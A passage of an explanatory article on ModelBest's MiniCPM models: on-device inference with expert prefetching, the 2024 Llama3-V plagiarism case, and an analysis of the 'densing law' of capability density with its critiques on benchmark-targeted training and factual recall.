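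A new training task may partly explain the better document results. Yu and colleagues took pages with known text, covered parts of them with noise, and trained the model to restore the words. The model could read words under light noise but had to infer fully hidden ones from the rest of the page. In a small trial, a model trained this way scored 617 on OCRBench, compared with 576 for training on text that a separate program had extracted.

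The other main advance was in video. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so the new compression layer turns up to six frames at a time into 64 tokens. A six-second clip at two frames per second takes 128 tokens, compared with 1,536 for Qwen2.5-VL. On Video-MME with subtitles, MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored 73.5 and finished in 0.26 hours on eight data-center chips. GLM-4.1V, a slightly larger model, scored 73.6 and took 2.63 hours.

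MiniCPM-V 4.6, from May 2026, is much smaller, with about 1.3B parameters in total according to *MiniCPM-V 4.6*, vLLM's guide to running the model. On the download page, *MiniCPM-V-4.6*, OpenBMB compares it with small open models and claims that it reaches the level of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 2B on many tests. OpenBMB now recommends allowing up to 36 slices per image, four times the old limit, so the extra detail seems to help.

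Outside developers have confirmed that the model runs on modest hardware. CoreAI Model Zoo's *MiniCPM-V-4.6*, an adaptation for Apple devices, reached about 51.5 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro. That is about six times the speed of the 2024 trial, but the model is less than a sixth of the size, which alone could account for most of the gain. *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes how to run the same model on a 15-year-old graphics card.

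MiniCPM-V 4.7 followed on 13 October 2026, with a 1B version and a 35B-A3B version. The larger version doesn't fit in most phones' memory; a phone with 12 gigabytes has about 8 available. ModelBest solved this by keeping most of the model in flash storage and loading only the experts needed for each token (辛, 2026, *对话面壁智能姚远*). A naive implementation generated 3 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, because the processor was often idle while the next experts loaded.

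The remedy is to predict which experts the next layer will need before the current layer has finished computing. This works because the inputs to neighbouring layers are very similar. *端侧AI的普惠时代已开启* (张, 2026) reports that in ModelBest's tests, the predictions covered more than 80% of the necessary experts in most cases. A wrong prediction slows the model down but doesn't change the answer, since the model's own router still makes the final selection.

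This and other improvements raised the speed to 13 tokens per second on the same phone, and the model used about 3 gigabytes of memory. 雁秋 (2026) reports in *把350亿参数模型塞进手机，面壁只完成了第一步* that it reached 20.5 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max, and later more than 30. A model with four times as many parameters as the 2024 model therefore runs faster and uses less memory, though on a much newer phone.

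ModelBest calls the October version "lossless". The guessing method is lossless, but quantization is not, and the fastest version loses a little more accuracy. 郑 notes in *35B开源模型流畅跑上手机，面壁智能祭出LES提速* that power use and heat during long sessions still need testing.

At launch, ModelBest compared the model with Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which has the same total and active parameter counts, and reported a higher overall score in less time, according to IT之家's *面壁智能发布端侧多模态大模型MiniCPM-V 4.7，3GB内存实现13+token/s解码* (2026). The 2024 claim, by contrast, was of matching a far larger closed model.

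### The Llama3-V case

On 29 May 2024, soon after the release of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, three developers launched a vision model called Llama3-V. Two of them, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, were undergraduates at Stanford University, and the third, Mustafa Aljadery, studied at the University of Southern California. They claimed that the model performed similarly to GPT-4V and cost only $500 to pre-train, according to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*.

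On 2 June a GitHub user pointed out that Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration file as the MiniCPM model, according to a timeline in Caixin's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024). Caixin also describes the code as almost identical. The same day, Sharma and Garg conceded that their architecture was "very similar", according to SCMP's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. Li Dahai, ModelBest's chief executive, publicly accused the team of copying on 3 June.

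Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of texts in ancient Chinese characters from the Warring States period (475–221 BC), and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM-V. Liu's team had scanned and labelled the slips character by character to teach MiniCPM-V to read them, and Liu told the state news agency Xinhua that they had never published this data. This was stronger evidence of copying than the similar code, which would not prove much on its own because both models used Llama 3 and anyone could download the MiniCPM code.

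The shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than the shared correct answers. Models trained separately would agree on correct answers, because each character has only one correct reading, but there is no reason to expect them to make the same mistakes. Copying the MiniCPM parameters is by far the simplest explanation. Liu was an interested party, but the Llama3-V developers never produced evidence of independent training.

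After the first questions about the model, the team hid it on Hugging Face, saying it had technical problems to fix. Sharma and Garg then apologised on X and said they had taken down all references to Llama3-V. Reports date the apology to 3 or 4 June, probably because of the time difference between California and China. According to the business news service Yicai, Sharma said that Aljadery had written the code, and that he and Garg had asked Aljadery for the training code and proof of originality but got no response. Sharma and Garg therefore admitted failing to check the work, but did not admit copying it themselves. These reports do not include Aljadery's account.

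The case is good evidence of where Llama3-V came from, and it shows that at least one outside team thought the MiniCPM model worth presenting as its own. But it doesn't strengthen the claim that a small model can equal larger ones. If Llama3-V was the MiniCPM model under another name, its high scores don't independently confirm the original result. The $500 figure isn't evidence of training costs either, since Yao and colleagues had collected about 570 million image-text pairs to train the original.

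Liu mainly criticised the Llama3-V team's conduct and did not object to reuse as such. According to Yicai, he said that AI develops through the sharing of algorithms, data and models, and pointed out that the MiniCPM model itself used Llama 3. In his view, the team had broken open-source rules, betrayed the trust of other contributors and failed to respect earlier work. Li expressed regret but also called the affair a kind of international recognition.

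Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote that he knew nothing about the project, which seemed to be the work of a few undergraduates. He called "fake it before you make it" an "ignoble product of Silicon Valley" and praised the open-source work at Tsinghua.

Xinhua went further, saying in a report also carried by Shine that the affair showed the United States was "far from omnipotent" in AI and comparing it to the fraud of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of a failed blood-testing company. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) quotes Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who criticised this use of the story and noted that the Chinese model rests on US architecture. Groenewegen-Lau added that borrowing goes in both directions and is normal as long as developers give credit. Liu was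 more measured, saying in the same report as Xinhua's remarks that Chinese research overall was still well behind the world's best.

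## What MiniCPM shows about the growth of capability density

The 2024 paper on MiniCPM-V opens with a chart titled "Moore's Law for MLLM?" (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model). Yao and colleagues plotted vision models by release date and size and coloured them by performance. A falling red line shows that models needed fewer parameters over time to match GPT-4V. A rising blue line shows, only qualitatively, the growing computing power of phones and laptops. The chart gives no formula for either line, and Yao and colleagues wrote only that one could "perhaps" call the trend a Moore's law.

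Four months later, Liu and several of the same colleagues estimated how fast capability density was growing in text models. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 open base models and concluded that the highest capability density doubles about every 3.3 months. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University, it covers 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. The 2024 preprint leaves multimodal models to future work, so its law doesn't cover the vision models in the original chart.

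### How to measure capability density

Capability density compares a model's size with the size of a reference model that does equally well:

```
capability density = effective parameter size / actual parameter size
```

The effective parameter size is the number of parameters the reference model would need to reach the same score. A 4B model that does as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 3.

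Applying this definition requires knowing how a reference model of any size would score. Training dozens of large models would cost too much, so Xiao and colleagues estimated the scores in two steps.

The first step goes from parameters to loss. Xiao and colleagues trained six small models, from 0.005B to 0.8B parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to test questions, including reasoning steps written by GPT-4o. Then they fitted a simpler version of the formula that Hu and colleagues had used, again with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

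```
L = a · N^(−α) + b · D^(−β)
```

The second step goes from loss to score. Models this small mostly guess at random on the tests, so Xiao and colleagues turned to larger MiniCPM-3 models and copies saved partway through their training. They fitted an S-shaped curve, in which c, γ, l and d are constants:

```
S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d
```

The score stays near chance while the loss is high, climbs as the loss falls, and flattens near a ceiling. Xiao and colleagues fitted the curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it also predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions.

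To find another model's density, they ran the two steps backwards, from score to loss and from loss to N, with D fixed at 1 trillion tokens. Dividing the resulting N by the model's actual size gives its density.

Xiao and colleagues used five tests: MMLU for knowledge, BBH for logic, MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. A straight line through the logarithms of the highest densities gives the densing law:

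```
ln(ρmax) = A · t + B
```

Here ρmax is the highest density at a given time and t is the number of days since the release of Llama-1. The fitted value of A is about 0.0073, so density doubles every ln(2)/A ≈ 95 days, or 3.1 months. The 3.3 months in the paper's summary corresponds to A rounded to 0.007.

### The example of MiniCPM and Mistral

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the law with the first MiniCPM. It came out on 1 February 2024, 127 days after Mistral-7B, and they describe its performance as comparable or better. With a doubling time of 95 days, the later model should need this fraction of the earlier one's parameters:

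```
2^(−127/95) ≈ 0.40
```

MiniCPM has 2.4B parameters, 34% as many as Mistral's 7B, which is slightly better than the law predicts. Including MiniCPM's token embedding table raises the figure to 39%, almost exactly on the trend.

This is weak support for the law, because the two models are equal only on average. MiniCPM did better in code and mathematics but much worse on MMLU. The law is based on five tests, of which three are in code and mathematics and only MMLU focuses on knowledge. A different mix of tests would give a different effective size.

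The result also depends on which model MiniCPM is compared with. Microsoft released Phi-2, which is about the same size, in December 2023, about seven weeks before MiniCPM. Under the law, the number of parameters needed should fall by about 30% in that time. But Phi-2 scored slightly higher than MiniCPM on the nine English-language tests, so this pair shows no gain. Establishing a rate requires many models and a consistent way to compare them.

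### MiniCPM as yardstick and data point

Xiao and colleagues included MiniCPM models among the 29 they measured, and also used MiniCPM to build the standard they measured against. The six small reference models were trained on MiniCPM3-4B's training text, and the curve relating loss to score comes from MiniCPM-3 models.

The reference curve can't favour MiniCPM over another model of the same size. On any one test, the calculation uses only a model's score and its size, so of two 4B models, the one with the higher score always has the higher density. The curve does affect comparisons between models of different sizes, because it determines how many extra parameters a higher score is worth. A different curve could therefore change the order of Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM3-4B.

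An error that multiplies every effective size by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If every effective size is doubled, for instance, all densities double and B rises, but A stays the same. An error that grows with the score does change the doubling time. For example, if the fitted α is 10% too low and the other constants are right, every difference in the logarithm of effective size comes out about 11% too large.

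Errors of this kind are quite possible because the yardstick extrapolates a long way. The largest of the six small models was trained on at most 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the trillion that the formula assumes. A density of 3 gives Gemma-2-9B an effective size of 27B, more than 30 times the size of the largest small model.

MiniCPM3-4B's own measured density of about 3 is also puzzling. According to Tsinghua University, the team's core hypothesis is that fully trained models of different sizes have the same density if they are made in the same way. Since the yardstick uses MiniCPM3-4B's own training text, one would expect a density near 1. The higher value presumably reflects a longer training run, other differences in training or an error in the extrapolation.

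The bigger risk to the trend is MiniCPM3-4B, which lies near the late, high end of the line, where a single point strongly affects the slope. If exam-like training material raised its scores, as it did for the first MiniCPM, the line is too steep. Still, the trend doesn't depend on MiniCPM alone, because Gemma-2-9B reached a similar density and the later study of 51 models found nearly the same rate.

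Xiao and colleagues also fitted the line only to the densest models at each date. This suits their claim about the highest density, but it makes the close fit less impressive. A record can never fall, so a line through successive records will rise even if most new models are no denser than old ones. We can therefore infer little from the law about a typical new model. Xiao and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-405B was one of the best open models but not one of the densest.

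### Training for the tests

Higher scores per parameter may also come from training that targets the tests. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models partly because the tuning data can resemble the test questions. But many developers, including ModelBest, now include such data when they train the base model. Xiao and colleagues admit that this makes their density estimates inaccurate and leave the problem to future work. They also say that some developers over-optimise for benchmarks, and plan to use newly written tests.

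Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured the effect of such preparation in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. With equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

They then gave every model the same extra practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they gave the practice only to older models, it produced a gap much like the original one.

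The newer models had probably not just memorised the answers. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, they led by 11 to 12 points when the questions came with a list of options. They had no real lead when the list was removed and each model was scored on the answer it gave the highest probability. On MMLU, their lead also almost disappeared without the list. Much of what looks like greater knowledge on MMLU is therefore skill at multiple-choice questions.

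This is a serious problem for the densing law, because MMLU is one of its five tests. It also undermines Xiao and colleagues' claim that density growth sped up by 50% after ChatGPT's release, since that comparison uses MMLU alone. But it doesn't refute the law, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues held training compute equal, while the law is about parameters.

### Fewer parameters, but not less training

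Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B. The table gives the training compute of both models, estimated with the usual formula, C = 6ND.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |

Meta released the two models nine months apart. In that time the number of parameters halved about once every three months, as the densing law predicts. But the training compute fell by only a seventh, because Meta trained the smaller model on much more text.

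Xiao and colleagues largely attribute the growth in density to more and better training data, and their method counts the gains from extra data as higher density. The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, however many the model under test used. Even with unlimited parameters, its loss can't fall below b · D^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens. As a heavily trained model approaches that limit, a small rise in its score produces a very large rise in its effective size.

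A model with a higher density needs fewer resources to run, which is what a phone maker cares about most. It didn't necessarily take fewer resources to train, as the 2024 experiment with the 0.036B model showed. The law is therefore better support for ModelBest's case for on-device models than for a general claim that AI training is becoming more efficient.

Falling prices are even weaker evidence. Xiao and colleagues point out that the price of a million tokens from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. But they acknowledge that better software for running models contributed to the drop, and the developers of the closed models involved don't publish the models' sizes.

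### Facts take up space

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that factual knowledge doesn't get denser. A model can learn a general method for solving equations and apply it to many problems, but it can't work out the year in which an obscure museum opened. It has to store that fact, and Li cites estimates that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, wrote 1,400 factual questions with the help of AI agents and public databases. They range from well-known facts to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li then fitted this formula to the results of 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026:

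```
accuracy = β0 + β1 · log10(N) + β2 · months
```

Without the time term, β1 is 0.149, so a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should gain 0.149 × log10(2)/3.5, or about 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

Li also estimated the monthly gain at a fixed size on four existing tests, using the scores that developers had published:

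| Test | Models | Gain per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Xiao and colleagues warned that other tests might lead to "slight variations" in the growth rate. These differences are larger than that, though ten models are too few to be sure about SimpleQA.

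Li calls the result a falsification of the densing law, while accepting that the law holds for reasoning. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence dispute that it is a falsification. They checked an earlier version of Li's study and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that Li's estimates of the size of closed models depended heavily on the scoring method. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that the paper had been published prematurely.

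The result about time, however, held up in all of their checks. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed models that Li had used to sort the questions by difficulty, and changed the scoring. None of these changes produced a gain close to what the densing law predicts. In their view, Li showed that open models of a given size aren't getting better at recalling rare facts, but the law was never meant to cover factual recall.

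That is a little generous to Xiao and colleagues, who chose MMLU to represent knowledge-intensive tasks. The multiple-choice effect may explain why MMLU scores rise while recall of rare facts doesn't. Still, the two results don't directly contradict each other, because Li's regression describes the average model and the densing law describes the best one.

Benjamin and Lawrence call the densing paper "very suspect", citing its tiny in-house reference models, missing controls and "statistical tricks". The first complaint is fair, given how far the paper extrapolates from those models. They don't give enough detail about the "statistical tricks" to assess that complaint.

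The law also probably can't hold indefinitely for knowledge. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, capability density would double almost nine times from February 2024 to September 2026, so a model with about 5 million parameters should be able to match the original MiniCPM-2.4B. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, that model could store at most about 2.5 megabytes of facts.

The recent MiniCPM models fit this pattern. MiniCPM5-2B, for instance, matched Qwen3.5-9B on the Artificial Analysis index but not in factual recall. Li also found that a model's total parameter count predicts its factual knowledge better than its active parameter count does. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B should therefore recall more facts than would be expected from its 2.77B active parameters.

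### Two years of models on one laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, tracks the best open model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout. The best score on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, doubling every 10.7 months on average.

This rate isn't directly comparable to the densing law's, which looks much faster. The law describes how many parameters a model needs to reach a fixed score, while the article tracks the score itself. Doubling a model's parameters doesn't normally double its score, and an index with a maximum of 100 can't keep doubling.

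The article also holds memory constant rather than the number of parameters. Its list starts with Llama 3, at 70B parameters, and ends with DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 284B. The larger model fits only because it is heavily quantized, and it runs fast enough because it uses 13B parameters per token. Some of the gain therefore comes from fitting more parameters into the same memory. The scores are for the full-precision versions, so they somewhat overstate how well the models perform on the laptop.

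The fixed memory is relevant to the blue line in the MiniCPM-V chart. Xiao and colleagues combined their law with a doubling of computing power per dollar every 2.1 years and concluded that the effective size of the largest model a chip can run doubles every 88 days. On this laptop, the memory limit didn't change in two years, so the gains had to come almost entirely from the models and from quantization.

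Two models in the article allow a comparison closer to the densing law. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from August 2025, scored 33 with 117B parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 in April 2026 with less than a quarter as many. By total parameters, density therefore rose more than fourfold, and the parameter count halved roughly every four months, even before counting the higher score. But gpt-oss-120B uses only 5.1B parameters per token, while the Qwen model uses all 27B, more than five times as many.
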